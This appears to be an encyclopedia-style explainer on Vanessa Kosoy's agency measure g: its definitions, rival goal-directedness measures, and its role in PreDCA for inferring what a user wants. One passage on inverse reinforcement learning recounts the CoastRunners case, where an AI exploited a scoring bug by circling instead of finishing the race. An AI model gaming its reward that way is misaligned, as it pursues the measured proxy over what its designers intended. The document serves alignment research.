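# Vanessa Kosoy's measure of agency g and its use in finding an AI's user

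## Why it is hard to say that behaviour has a goal

The agency measure g expresses in bits how agentic a policy or program is, meaning how well its behaviour fits the description of something skilfully pursuing a goal. Vanessa Kosoy proposed it as part of her work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them. Roughly, g is the length of the shortest program that would serve some goal as well as the policy does, minus the length of the shortest description of that goal. Kosoy needs such a number for PreDCA, her proposal for an AI that finds the agents in its model of the world, works out what they want and picks out its user among them.

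### Policies, goals and bits

A walker looks at the sky every morning and then takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. The sky is an *observation*, the choice is an *action*, and the record of all past observations and actions is a *history*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history. A *utility function* U gives each history a score, with higher scores for better histories. The walker's might count the days the walker stays dry and subtract a little for each day spent carrying the umbrella. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, the utility is usually a sum of the rewards at each step, with later rewards counting for less.

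The walker does not know how the weather works. An *environment* is one complete hypothesis about how it works, in the form of a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation after any history. A *prior* is a probability distribution over environments before any evidence. A policy is optimal for a utility function and a prior if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

*Description complexity*, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. If the walker decides whether to take an umbrella based on the last ten days' skies, each cloudy or clear, there are 1,024 possible sequences, so the policy is a table with 1,024 entries, each "take" or "leave". The rule "take it if today is cloudy" fills the table with one line of code, so the table's K is small. If coin tosses fill the table, almost certainly no program much shorter than the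 table will reproduce it, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. Fewer than one table in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself.

K also yields a formal version of Occam's razor. A *simplicity prior* gives a hypothesis of complexity K a weight of about 2^−K, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The simplicity prior over all computable environments is called the Solomonoff prior, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff.

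K depends on the choice of programming language. A program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall the theorem that changing the universal machine, the idealised computer that can run any program, changes K by at most a constant. But that constant can be arbitrarily large. If a policy takes 40 bits in one language and a goal takes 30, another language may reverse the order. A difference in K is meaningful only when it is much larger than the length of any interpreter worth considering.

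### A test that everything passes

Defining a policy as having a goal if it is optimal for some utility function and some prior doesn't work, because every policy meets that definition. For example, a reward function could give 1 whenever the walker with the coin-toss table does what the table prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The walker would then get the maximum reward in every possible environment, and so be optimal for any prior. A rock is likewise optimal for a reward function that rewards lying still.

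A contrived prior can have the same effect even when the reward is ordinary. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy and build an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. As soon as the agent deviates, it enters "hell", where the reward is zero forever. Their prior puts most of its weight on this environment and the small remainder on a normal mixture of all computable environments.

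Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the weights are in the ratio 10 to 1. The agent's belief in hell is then 10/11. It stays at 10/11 as long as the agent never strays from the policy, because both hypotheses then predict the same observations. Straying has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so following the policy is the only optimal choice as long as its expected value is above 0.1. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. It gives some weight to every computable environment, so requiring priors to be open-minded would not exclude it.

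The same construction undermines an earlier measure of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a policy's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. By definition, the top score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which maximises expected reward on the Solomonoff prior. Leike and Hutter showed that a different choice of universal machine can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and the score of any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, but there is no comparable limit on the change in these scores. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy also objects that the Legg-Hutter measure treats the reward as something the agent observes, which amounts to fixing the goal in advance, so the measure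 does not help when a system's goal is unknown.

### Armstrong's impossibility claim

Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It is attractive because rewards written by hand can go wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI trained on the game's score found a bug that let it score points by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. If an AI could infer people's goals from their behaviour, nobody would have to write those goals down.

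Most methods of this kind assume that people act optimally, perhaps with some random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a method that allows only for random noise will treat those mistakes as evidence of what people want. To avoid this, a method has to infer the reward function together with the *planner*, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including any biases.

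Stuart Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, argues that behaviour cannot separate what an agent wants from how rational it is. He imagines an agent with two buttons, A and B, and a third, X, that only an outsider can press. The agent keeps pressing A until someone presses X, then switches to B until X is pressed again. Perhaps the agent wants A pressed, and X is a kind of "coercive brain surgery". Perhaps it wants B pressed, and X frees it from "annoying social obligations". Or perhaps X changes which button gives it pleasure, and the agent is fully rational throughout. We already know the agent's complete program, so no further observation can show which of the three readings is right.

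Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this formally. They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always performs the policy. Acting on a wrong guess about the reward function can also lead to bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI does without knowing the reward function, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

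The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations, and the paper's main result is that this does not help. Applying a planner to a reward function is a short step, so no planner-reward pair that yields a policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd pairs come close to that floor:

- the planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which always takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward for following the policy;
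- a planner that greedily seeks the lowest immediate reward, with a penalty for following the policy.

For any sensible pair of planner and reward function, reversing both produces identical behaviour. The reversed pair's description is only a couple of minus signs longer, so a preference for short descriptions cannot be used to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

The mirror image is hard to rule out. The rest of the argument is weaker, because it also needs the sensible reading of human behaviour to be more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They point out, for instance, that a full account of human bias must specify how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This makes it plausible that the sensible reading is long, but human behaviour is complicated,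 and the sensible reading might still be the shortest one that produces it. Even then, the absurd pairs would be longer by at most a constant, and further observation would not widen the gap.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, because people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. They call these normative assumptions and propose looking for a minimal set of them rather than giving up on inverse reinforcement learning. In the discussion under his post, Armstrong describes the theorem as an obstacle he wants to get around. Kosoy, by contrast, thinks behaviour alone can reveal a goal if it is agentic enough.

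### Charging for the goal

Kosoy's first repair was to penalise complicated goals and priors. Armstrong and Mindermann look at the total length of an explanation, whereas Kosoy compares the explanation with the policy it explains, and requires the policy π to be much more complex than the utility function U and the prior ζ together. The made-to-measure reward fails this test because its description has to include the policy, which makes K(U) about as large as K(π). The dogmatic prior fails for the same reason, since it contains a copy of the policy it protects. Because K is fixed only up to a constant, the difference in complexity has to be large to count.

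She then thought she had found a fatal flaw. "The optimal policy for U and ζ" is itself a description of the policy, and a short one. It seems to follow that

K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c,

where c is the few bits needed to express "find the optimal policy for". An optimal policy could then never be more complex than its goal and prior by more than c bits. The old test had let every policy in, and this one would keep out even a perfect agent.

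Kosoy avoids this problem with a complexity measure, C, that counts the time and memory a program uses as well as its length. The rules of chess fit on a page, and so does a program that searches every possible continuation for the best move, but nobody could run that program to the end. C counts the logarithm of the time, so a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as writing the right n bits into the program. A goal can therefore be simple under C while the policy that achieves it is complex, which restores the gap between them.

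Kosoy later corrected herself, saying that the flaw was not fatal even without the penalty for computation. K(π) is the length of the shortest *program* that produces π, and a phrase can identify an object without being a program that produces it. For example, each environment in the Solomonoff prior is computable, but the mixture is not, because no general procedure can tell which programs will go on to produce output and which will run forever without producing any. Kosoy's penalty for priors is zero for the Solomonoff prior. An optimal policy for such a prior can also be uncomputable, as AIXI is on the usual choices of universal machine. No program produces such a policy, so its K is infinite, however short the description of the goal. On a dogmatic prior, though, the optimal policy may be a dull, computable routine.

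Kosoy kept both versions, using K for a theory without limits on computing and C for one with them. The C version is more realistic, since no real machine or person follows an uncomputable policy.

### The Learning-Theoretic Agenda

The measure is part of Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic Agenda, a programme to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She hopes for results like those in cryptography, which would show that an AI design is aligned under stated assumptions. The assumptions would still need checking against the real system, but she prefers that to a chain of heuristic steps, any of which might contain an unnoticed error. She also doubts that experiments without a theory reveal how a system will behave at new scales. Much of the work concerns guarantees about learning, such as a proof that an agent which starts out ignorant comes to act optimally for whichever hypothesis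 is true, and how fast. The agenda is about agents because the dangers she has in mind come from systems that model the world and plan towards goals nobody wanted, and because the protection she envisages would also be an agent. Its starting point is AIXI, an ideal agent whose goal is given. People are not ideal and their utility functions are unknown, so the theory also needs what she calls a descriptive part, which would identify which real systems are agents, and of what kind, without assuming a goal beforehand. She wants it for learning human values and for studying how agents arise unplanned, through evolution or inside an AI in training.

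All the definitions above are *cartesian*, meaning that they separate the agent from its environment in advance and describe the world through the agent's own actions and observations. A *physicalist* theory describes the whole universe from outside, and the agent has to find itself in it. In Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that the agent does this by searching for the places where its own source code is running. PreDCA takes the physicalist view because its AI must find a user without being told where the user's boundaries are.

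## How g is defined, and how it relates to optimization power

Kosoy has written a cartesian definition of g and a physicalist one. In the cartesian definition, a policy π has an intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some prior ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ0||ζ) + C(U) + g.

"At least as well" means with at least as high an expected utility, measured by U under the prior ζ. C(U) is the complexity of describing the goal, and D_KL(ζ0||ζ) is a penalty for a prior that is far from ζ0. A policy's g is the largest number that satisfies the inequality for some choice of U and ζ, so the goal's complexity has already been subtracted from it.

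The left side uses the lowest C of any policy that does at least as well as π, and that policy need not be π itself. Suppose a chess program has a C of 5,000 bits, but the simplest program that wins as often has a C of 900 bits, so only 900 bits count. If the rules of chess take 300 bits to describe and the prior takes none, g is at least 600 bits.

### Pricing the prior and the computation

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares ζ with ζ0, the simplicity prior that gives each environment a weight of about 2^−C. The divergence is zero if ζ is the same as ζ0, and at most 3 bits if ζ gives every environment at least an eighth of the weight that ζ0 does.

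Kosoy meant this penalty to stop anyone from hiding the policy in the prior. As written, though, it penalises a prior for neglecting ordinary hypotheses but barely penalises it for adding an elaborate one. If the dogmatic prior gives "hell" a weight of 10/11 and leaves the other 1/11 to ζ0, every ordinary hypothesis keeps at least an eleventh of its weight under ζ0. The penalty is then at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, however complex the protected policy is, so even a table of coin tosses could get a high g. Kosoy's later definition fixes this by basing the penalty on a full description of the prior.

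C itself puts a price on five resources. Kosoy represents a policy as a program that builds a circuit, which then handles each observation as it comes, much as a training run produces a neural network that afterwards works on its own. The resources are:

- the length of the program;
- the time the program takes to build the circuit, comparable to training time;
- the memory the program needs while building it;
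- the size of the circuit, which stands for the time each step takes;
- the memory the circuit needs.

Kosoy sets the price of length at 1 and leaves the other prices open.

For example, suppose an agent sees 200-bit numbers, each the product of two large primes, and its goal is to reply with one of the primes. The goal is simple to describe, because a short and fast program can check an answer by division. Finding an answer by trial division takes about 2^100 steps. C increases by one bit each time the running time doubles, so trial division adds about 100 bits to C. If trial division were the best method, a policy that always replied correctly would therefore have a g of about 100 bits. Real factoring algorithms are much faster, so the actual g is lower.

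Replacing C with K, and ζ0 with the Solomonoff prior, gives an unbounded version of g that ignores how much computation a policy needs. The factoring policy's g would be almost zero in this version, because a short program can factor numbers by trial division.

Either version of g can be infinite. The unbounded version is infinite when no computable policy does as well as π, and the version with C is infinite when no finite machine does. A policy with infinite g must be optimal, because if a better one existed, a good enough computable approximation of it would match π and have finite complexity. Kosoy calls these policies perfectly goal-directed, and AIXI is one of them. She also thinks that a policy that is perfect under a small penalty on computation remains perfect under a larger one, so the smallest penalty at which a policy becomes perfect could serve as another measure of its intelligence.

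### The 2023 version

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives a revised unbounded definition the name Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It allows only Solomonoff priors, one for each universal machine M, and charges for describing the goal and the machine together:

g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

The minimum is over all policies π′ that score at least as high as π on U under M's prior. The penalty for M rules out a dogmatic prior, because that prior's machine has to contain a copy of π.

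g exceeds K(π) by at most a constant, and Kosoy interprets it as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. There are computable policies with arbitrarily high g in which nearly the whole description contributes. Kosoy calls the definition tentative, and many questions about it remain open, including how densely the possible values of g are spaced.

In the discussion under the article, a reader objects that a powerful optimiser can be a very short program. For example, a program could approximate AIXI for a goal U, with a parameter n that sets how close the approximation is. Its K would be about K(U), plus the bits needed to describe n, plus a constant. Some extremely large numbers have very short descriptions, so the program could pursue U very well while being only slightly more complex than U, and its g would be small. Kosoy agrees, and for this reason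 regards the unbounded version as a toy model. She expects a realistic version to use a complexity measure that counts computation, as C does.

### Scoring a program against random policies

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, give the physicalist definition. It scores a program G, in pursuit of a given loss function L, by comparing it with policies drawn at random from a baseline ξ:

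g(G|ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr over π∼ξ of [loss of π ≤ loss of G].

The loss of π is the expected loss, under the prior ζ, if G behaved as π does. Computing it requires the bridge transform, an operation that identifies which computations a physical universe runs. L may refer to G's own source code, because "maximise my own happiness" is a different goal for each agent that has it, unlike "maximise Alice's happiness".

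The probability in the formula is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as G. Some summaries mistakenly describe it as the chance that a random policy does worse, which would give an excellent agent a score close to 0 bits.

Suppose an agent presses left or right ten times, U is the number of lefts, and the baseline is uniform over the 1,024 possible sequences.

| Lefts pressed | Sequences with at least as many lefts | g relative to U, in bits |
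|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

A uniform baseline can give a high g to a policy that succeeds by doing something simple. "Always press left" is a very short program, so a simplicity baseline might give it a weight of 1/8. A policy drawn at random from that baseline would then get the maximum utility at least one time in eight, so no policy could have a g(G|U) above 3 bits. Kosoy and Appel suggest simplicity priors for both ξ and ζ.

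This definition takes the loss function as given and doesn't subtract its complexity, K(U), so that has to be done separately. If the walker's goal is to follow the coin-toss table, only one table in 2^1,024 does as well, so g(G|U) is 1,024 bits on a uniform baseline. But K(U) is also about 1,024 bits, so the net agency score, g(G|U) − K(U), is close to zero. Kosoy says the difference between her two definitions is a matter of convenience, and that it would be straightforward to write a cartesian version for a fixed goal or a physicalist version that searches over goals.

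An important difference is that, with a simplicity baseline, no program G can have an infinite physicalist g, because G's own policy is among those that do at least as well as G, and the baseline gives that policy some weight. Physicalism therefore has no obvious counterpart to AIXI. Kosoy and Appel still expect programs with arbitrarily high finite g to exist, since a program could obtain its own source code and then search by brute force for a good enough policy.

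Kosoy is fairly optimistic that her definition of g is close to correct, though she sees room for quibbles over the details.

### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a similar measure, *optimization power*. It is −log₂ of the share of possible outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one reached. If that share is 1/1,024, the optimization power is 10 bits. Kosoy calls her cartesian g "essentially the same" as optimization power when U and ζ are fixed, the outcomes are policies, and each policy has measure 2^−C.

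Because g counts policies instead of outcomes, luck doesn't raise it. If one lottery ticket in 16 million wins, the winner's outcome represents about 24 bits of optimization power. But the policy "buy a ticket" has the same expected utility for everyone who follows it, so they all have the same g.

The definition also distinguishes a hard task from a complicated record of actions. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) gives the example of an environment that outputs an endless patternless sequence and rewards the agent for copying it. The agent's actions are as complex as the sequence, but its policy is trivial. The paper measures a task's difficulty by the lowest complexity of any best policy. Kosoy's cartesian definition is similar, but it uses the lowest complexity of any policy as good as the one under study, so it can also grade mediocre agents.

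Kosoy's two definitions are similar but can give different values. The cartesian definition uses the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well as π, while the physicalist definition uses −log Pr, where Pr is the total weight of all such policies. With a simplicity baseline, a policy of complexity K has a weight of at least about 2^−K, so −log Pr is at most the complexity of the simplest such policy, up to a constant. It can be much lower. For example, if a million policies do equally well and each has a complexity of 40 bits and a weight of about 2^−40, their total weight is about 2^−20, so −log Pr is about 20 bits rather than 40.

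In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says she does not know whether this difference disappears, up to a constant, once one subtracts a penalty for the goal and the machine and picks the best pair. She slightly prefers the version that uses the simplest policy, because she can show that it has policies whose whole description contributes to their agency. She cannot yet show this for the other version.

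### Rival measures

ADAM is far less sensitive to the choice of universal machine than Legg and Hutter's measure. Changing the machine changes ADAM by at most a constant, because it searches over priors as well as goals and penalizes the complexity of both. When a definition takes the prior as given, changing only the machine that measures complexity still matters little, but Kosoy points out that changing the prior along with it can matter a lot. This also applies to the physicalist g, which takes ζ as an input.

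In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. For a given utility function, they find the most random policy at each attainable level of expected utility. A policy's *maximum entropy goal-directedness* is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts its behaviour than uniform guessing does. For ten button presses, where the utility function U is the number of left presses, this is 10 bits for ten lefts, about 5.3 for nine and 0 for five.

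Pressing right ten times also scores 10 bits, because MacDermott and colleagues consider reliably doing the worst thing just as goal-directed as reliably doing the best. Kosoy's g relative to U is zero here, although the simple goal "press right as often as possible" would explain the behaviour.

Their measure also scores easy goals lower. In a small grid world with a cliff, they widened the target from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time. Its goal-directedness towards the true target fell as the target grew. When they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares and so fitted a narrower goal. Kosoy's g would be higher for the narrower goal only if that goal gained more bits than it added to the description.

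MacDermott and colleagues avoid goals tailored to fit a system's behavior by choosing which variables a goal may refer to and excluding the system's own actions. They mention Kosoy's solution, a penalty for complex utility functions, as an alternative. If a system pursues something that the chosen variables leave out, its score will be misleadingly low. But they have algorithms that compute their measure in small problems, and g has nothing comparable.

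Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that computing Kosoy's measure requires a maximum over all utility functions and all universal machines. They suggest a ratio that takes less computation. It compares the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and solving for it almost optimally with the probability of getting the same policy by drawing one at random. They trained classifiers to estimate this ratio on random problems with ten states and four actions. Policies that scored as more goal-directed reached more states and were less likely to get stuck repeating one.

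A proposal from 2025 measures intelligence by how well an agent tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as gathering energy, which help with almost any final goal. As with g, an AI that wants paperclips would not score badly for making few staples. But an agent whose goal is to destroy itself quickly would score badly however skilful it was, and an agent that only has to answer one question has no chance to pursue instrumental goals. Since computing g involves searching for the goal that fits the behaviour, g could be high for a skilful agent in both cases, but it is much harder to compute.

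### How often chance produces a high g

A random policy can look purposeful by luck. With ten presses and a uniform baseline, a random sequence has an 11 in 1,024 chance, or about 2^−6.5, of scoring 6.5 bits or more. For any fixed goal, the chance that a policy drawn from the baseline has a g(G|U) of n bits or more is at most 2^−n. In this respect, g(G|U) is like a p-value on a logarithmic scale, where a p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance.

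Trying many goals until one fits makes flukes more likely, and subtracting K(U) compensates for this. Under the usual convention that no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights 2^−K(U) of all goals add up to at most 1. Adding up the chance of a fluke for each goal then shows that a policy drawn from the baseline has at most a 2^−n chance of a net agency score of n bits or more for even one goal. For n = 20, this chance is less than one in a million.

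Kosoy's broader conjecture about ADAM is that, for any computable procedure that turns coin tosses into policies, the average g of those policies is at most the procedure's K plus a constant. Without coin tosses this is easy to see, because a program cannot output a policy much more complex than itself, and g cannot exceed the policy's complexity by more than a constant. With coin tosses, a short program can output very complex policies, and the conjecture is that almost none of that complexity serves a goal. Xu and Rivera state as a fact that random policies have a g near zero, but Kosoy has not proved it. The p-value argument does not prove it either, because ADAM uses the complexity of the simplest equally good policy, which can be much higher than −log Pr.

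## From g to what an agent wants

A program can have a high g relative to many goals at once. A chess player who wins most games also captures many pieces and collects prize money. To weigh such goals against each other, Kosoy's talk on PreDCA gives each utility function U a probability:

P(U) ∝ 2^(g(G|U) − K(U)).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the weights must be divided by their total to add up to 1. The factor 2^−K(U) is a simplicity prior over goals, and 2^g(G|U) gives more weight to goals that G serves well. Suppose one goal takes 10 bits to describe, and one random policy in 2^20 serves it as well as G does. Another goal takes 14 bits, and only one random policy in 2^30 serves it as well as G does. The combined exponents are 20 − 10 = 10 and 30 − 14 = 16, so the second goal is 2^6 = 64 times as probable.

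The exponent is the net agency score, so the most probable goal is the one that gives the program the highest score. A single search over goals therefore finds both the program's most probable goal and how much of an agent it is.

In the usual form of Bayes' rule, the second factor would be the probability of the behaviour given the goal. 2^g can't be that probability, because it is never less than 1. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), written by a team in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, argues that Bayes' rule still yields Kosoy's formula if an observer has strong prior knowledge that the agent is competent and the likelihood of that knowledge grows exponentially with g. The team thinks that for a person the likelihood should rise with g and then fall, since people are capable but far from perfect. They also doubt that one bit of competence should count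 the same as one bit of simplicity. They would look for the best relative weight by trying to recover the goals of simpler test agents.

A commenter asked the team how this fits with Armstrong's result that simplicity alone cannot separate an agent's goal from its irrationality. The team answered that their prior also favours capable agents. This is consistent with Armstrong's theorem and adds an assumption of the kind he said was missing. For example, it counts against the interpretation that a strong chess player is trying to lose and failing. Almost any random policy loses at least as often as the player does, so the player's g relative to the goal of losing is close to zero.

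### Goals made to fit

A reader objected to Kosoy that a short wrapper turns the goal "act exactly like this policy" back into the policy, so the policy's complexity is at most the goal's complexity plus a small constant. Kosoy agreed, and said this was why the goal's net score is close to zero and her framework rejects it.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had met a similar difficulty in *Agents and Devices*. They calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a "device", meaning a plain rule from inputs to outputs, by starting from even odds and checking which kind of description predicts the behaviour better. For AlphaGo's policy network, a device description is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. But if only length counts, a device description can include a general-purpose planner, and the agent description is then shorter by at most the length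 of that planner. Penalizing devices for computing time removes this limit, but then nearly everything may look like an agent, because agents aren't penalized for the time they spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for describing the utility function to compensate. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The only possible goals are to reach one of the balloons, so no goal could be made to fit the triangle's path. The method classed some paths as the work of agents and others as the work of devices.

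The wrapper objection is stronger if the baseline is uniform. In comments on *PreDCA*, the researcher carado's overview of Kosoy's talk, a reader supposed that the number of actions a person takes exceeds the number of bits needed to specify the person's brain. The formula would then seem to assign the person the goal of acting exactly like that brain. The assumption about length matters, though a second reader thought it unnecessary because, with N possible actions, each action added to the goal costs one more symbol and divides the share of equally good policies by N. A symbol with N possible values takes log₂ N bits, which is exactly how much g rises, so listing actions one by one gives no net gain. The made-to-fit goal has a net gain only when specifying the brain takes fewer bits than listing the actions.

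Suppose an agent presses left or right 100 times, and 90 of the presses are left, in a pattern that takes 20 bits to describe. The goal "press left" takes 3 bits to describe, and the goal "copy this pattern" takes 23.

| Baseline | Goal | g(G\|U) | K(U) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Press left | 55.9 | 3 | 52.9 |
| Uniform | Copy this pattern | 100 | 23 | 77 |
| Simplicity | Press left | about 3 | 3 | about 0 |
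| Simplicity | Copy this pattern | about 20 | 23 | about −3 |

The objection is correct for the uniform baseline. About 2^44.1 of the 2^100 possible sequences have at least 90 lefts, which gives "press left" its 55.9 bits. Only one sequence copies the pattern perfectly, so the made-to-fit goal gets all 100 bits and is about 18 million times as probable as "press left".

A simplicity baseline changes both numbers. g relative to "press left" is now at most about 3 bits, because the policy "always press left" is only 3 bits long. The agent's own policy has a weight of about 2^−20, so g relative to the pattern is about 20 bits. The made-to-fit goal now loses, but only by 3 bits, and a different programming language could easily reverse that. The agent shows little agency under either goal, which seems right because a 20-bit program can reproduce its behaviour.

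The gap widens when the agent does something difficult. Suppose the chess program with a C of 5,000 bits still has a net score of about 600 for winning. If the baseline gives each program a weight of about 2^−C, "copy this program" has a g of about 5,000 and a penalty of slightly more than 5,000, so its net score is just below zero. On such a baseline, the goal of copying the agent always scores about zero. A sensible goal's lead over it is therefore roughly the sensible goal's own net score, so the formula rules out this rival more safely when the program is more agentic.

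### Whether a capable agent has only one goal

Beating the copying goal is not enough to identify what an agent wants, because two sensible goals might both score well but call for different actions. Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions. Formally, if a policy has an intelligence of at least g relative to each of two pairs of a goal and a prior, and g is high enough, then any policy that is optimal for one pair should be almost optimal for the other.

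A reader pointed out that this would not identify U, since two different goals can share an optimal policy. Kosoy replied that she wants behaviour that serves the unknown goal, which may not require knowing the goal exactly. If the observed agent were already optimal, a helper could copy it. She hopes for theorems about an agent that pursues a goal as well as possible with limited computing power, and a helper that uses more computing power to pursue the same goal as well as possible. She thought her formal statement was false, but that some other version might be true.

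*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes a narrower conjecture. Kosoy doesn't expect a rock to have a canonical utility function, so she considers the opposite extreme, where g is infinite, the prior is known and the policy is AIXI for some computable utility function. Even there, small changes to a limited number of rewards might not change the best policy. She therefore conjectures only that if one policy is AIXI for two utility functions, they are locally equivalent, meaning that near any given infinite history, one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

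In the discussion under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked whether squaring a utility function with values between 0 and 1 would give a counterexample, since the best outcome stays the same. Kosoy said it would not, because squaring changes expected values. For example, a certain utility of 0.5 is better than an even chance of 0.9 or 0, which is worth 0.45. After squaring, the gamble is better, because it is worth about 0.41 and the certain option is worth 0.25.

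The same reader then asked about changes far from anything the agent would do, such as giving a weird Go position a utility of −1.01 instead of −1. This time Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated. If the optimal policy never takes a certain action, it remains optimal when the utility of every history following that action is set to zero. Another reader constructed two goals that are not locally equivalent even though always taking the same action is optimal for both. That policy is too simple to have infinite g, so the example does not cover the case Kosoy cares about most. The reader suspects that the problem persists in that case but found it hard to construct an example.

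Changing the value of a path the agent never takes is harmless if the helper has the same options and information as the agent. But a helper with better information might find that this path is the best one. The agent's behaviour would then be little evidence of how much the agent would value what lies along it.

In *Project proposal*, a SERI MATS team set out to test Kosoy's definition of agency, and she replied with two theorems she would like to see. The first is that, if an agent has a very high g, one can infer the long-run behaviour of its utility function almost unambiguously. The second is that if a helper infers an agent's goal and then pursues it with some advantage, such as seeing more of the world, the agent should end up better off in the long run than it could have been on its own. Kosoy was fairly optimistic that some formula like hers is correct, but she was far from confident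 in this one, which she called her best guess after a short time thinking about it. She said that proving non-trivial theorems of this kind would make her much more confident in it.

The second theorem is needed because the first could hold and still be useless. Kosoy expects exact inference only as g approaches infinity, but an agent with infinite g is already optimal and needs no help. At any finite g, errors in the inferred goal might do more harm than the helper's skill does good, so the helper needs a large enough advantage over the agent. Extra senses and actions could provide this, but if the goal refers to the agent's own experiences, the helper might satisfy it by having the apparent experience of a happy person, without helping the person. Kosoy prefers to give the helper more computing power, so that it can run calculations faster than the agent or run ones the agent cannot.

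### Mistakes and preferences

People are far from optimal, so the formula has to account for their mistakes by either a lack of skill, which lowers g, or unusual tastes, which complicate the utility function U. *Finding Goals in the World Model* predicts that low skill will usually be the better explanation, because weird exceptions make U longer. But an exception that adds 20 bits to U is the better explanation if it raises g by more than 20 bits.

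Suppose a chess player never gives up the queen, even when doing so would win the game. Judged by wins alone, the player is only as good as a 600-bit program, and the goal takes 300 bits to describe, for a net score of 300. If the goal is instead "win without ever giving up the queen", which takes 320 bits, the player might be as good as a 900-bit program, for a net score of 580. Under the formula, the mistake would count as a preference, and a helper that relied on it would protect the queen and lose games. Random slips can't count as skill under any goal, because choosing between two moves at random never has a higher expected utility than always choosing the better one.

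Kosoy thinks most human irrationality is of the less troublesome sort, which she attributes to limited computing power and information, random noise, and errors that vanish in the long run. Her reason is that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and change it when they learn about it, unless it is too minor to bother with. For example, a chess player who never gives up the queen might start doing so after a coach shows them the wins they missed. A policy covers every possible history, including those with the coach, and "never give up the queen" fits those histories badly. However, "never give up the queen until a coach objects" fits them well and is only slightly longer, so the player's willingness to learn does not settle what the player wants.

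*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that human biases may be too numerous and systematic for even a very capable framework to tell shared values from the quirks of a civilisation. The chess example suggests that systematic biases are the ones to worry about. In the comments on *Finding Goals in the World Model*, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner objected that people should be modelled the way they want to be modelled, which a score for agency and simplicity does not take into account. He would feed the preferences the AI has inferred back into its choice of model, but neither he nor the team knew how to formalise this.

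The formula might also find what people want now and miss what they would want if they were wiser. One commenter on *PreDCA* compares happiness measured by chemical states in the brain with a fuller notion, on which keeping brains happy in vats would not count. The chemical version is probably simpler, and ordinary human behaviour may serve both about equally well, so the chemical version would get more weight. People's behaviour would distinguish the two if they were offered the vat and refused. For the fuller notion to get more weight, such refusals have to add more to g than the fuller notion adds to K(U), and nobody has estimated either number.

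Some critics reject the approach because they think people have no utility functions. Kosoy answers that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" already presupposes that people have more or less definite values. She compares such values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astrophysics even though it is not perfectly well defined, since it is unclear exactly which particles belong to the sun. She would start with the simple model, but is willing to extend the theory if people turn out to consist of several agents or to have preferences that shift over time. Her argument is a good reason to try the model, but it does not show that the formula would find the right values.

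### Goals in a learned world model

*Finding Goals in the World Model* adapts the formula to a more conventional kind of AI. The team assumed that the first human-level AI would resemble EfficientZero, a system that learns a model of its environment and searches it for good actions. In their design, the world model learns only to predict observations. A component called the "Agentometer" works with a classifier to find the policy of the AI's operator inside the world model. The "Utiliscope" then turns that policy into a probability distribution over utility functions. Calculating g means replacing the operator's policy with random policies inside the world model. A separate planner then searches for actions that score well on the inferred utility function.

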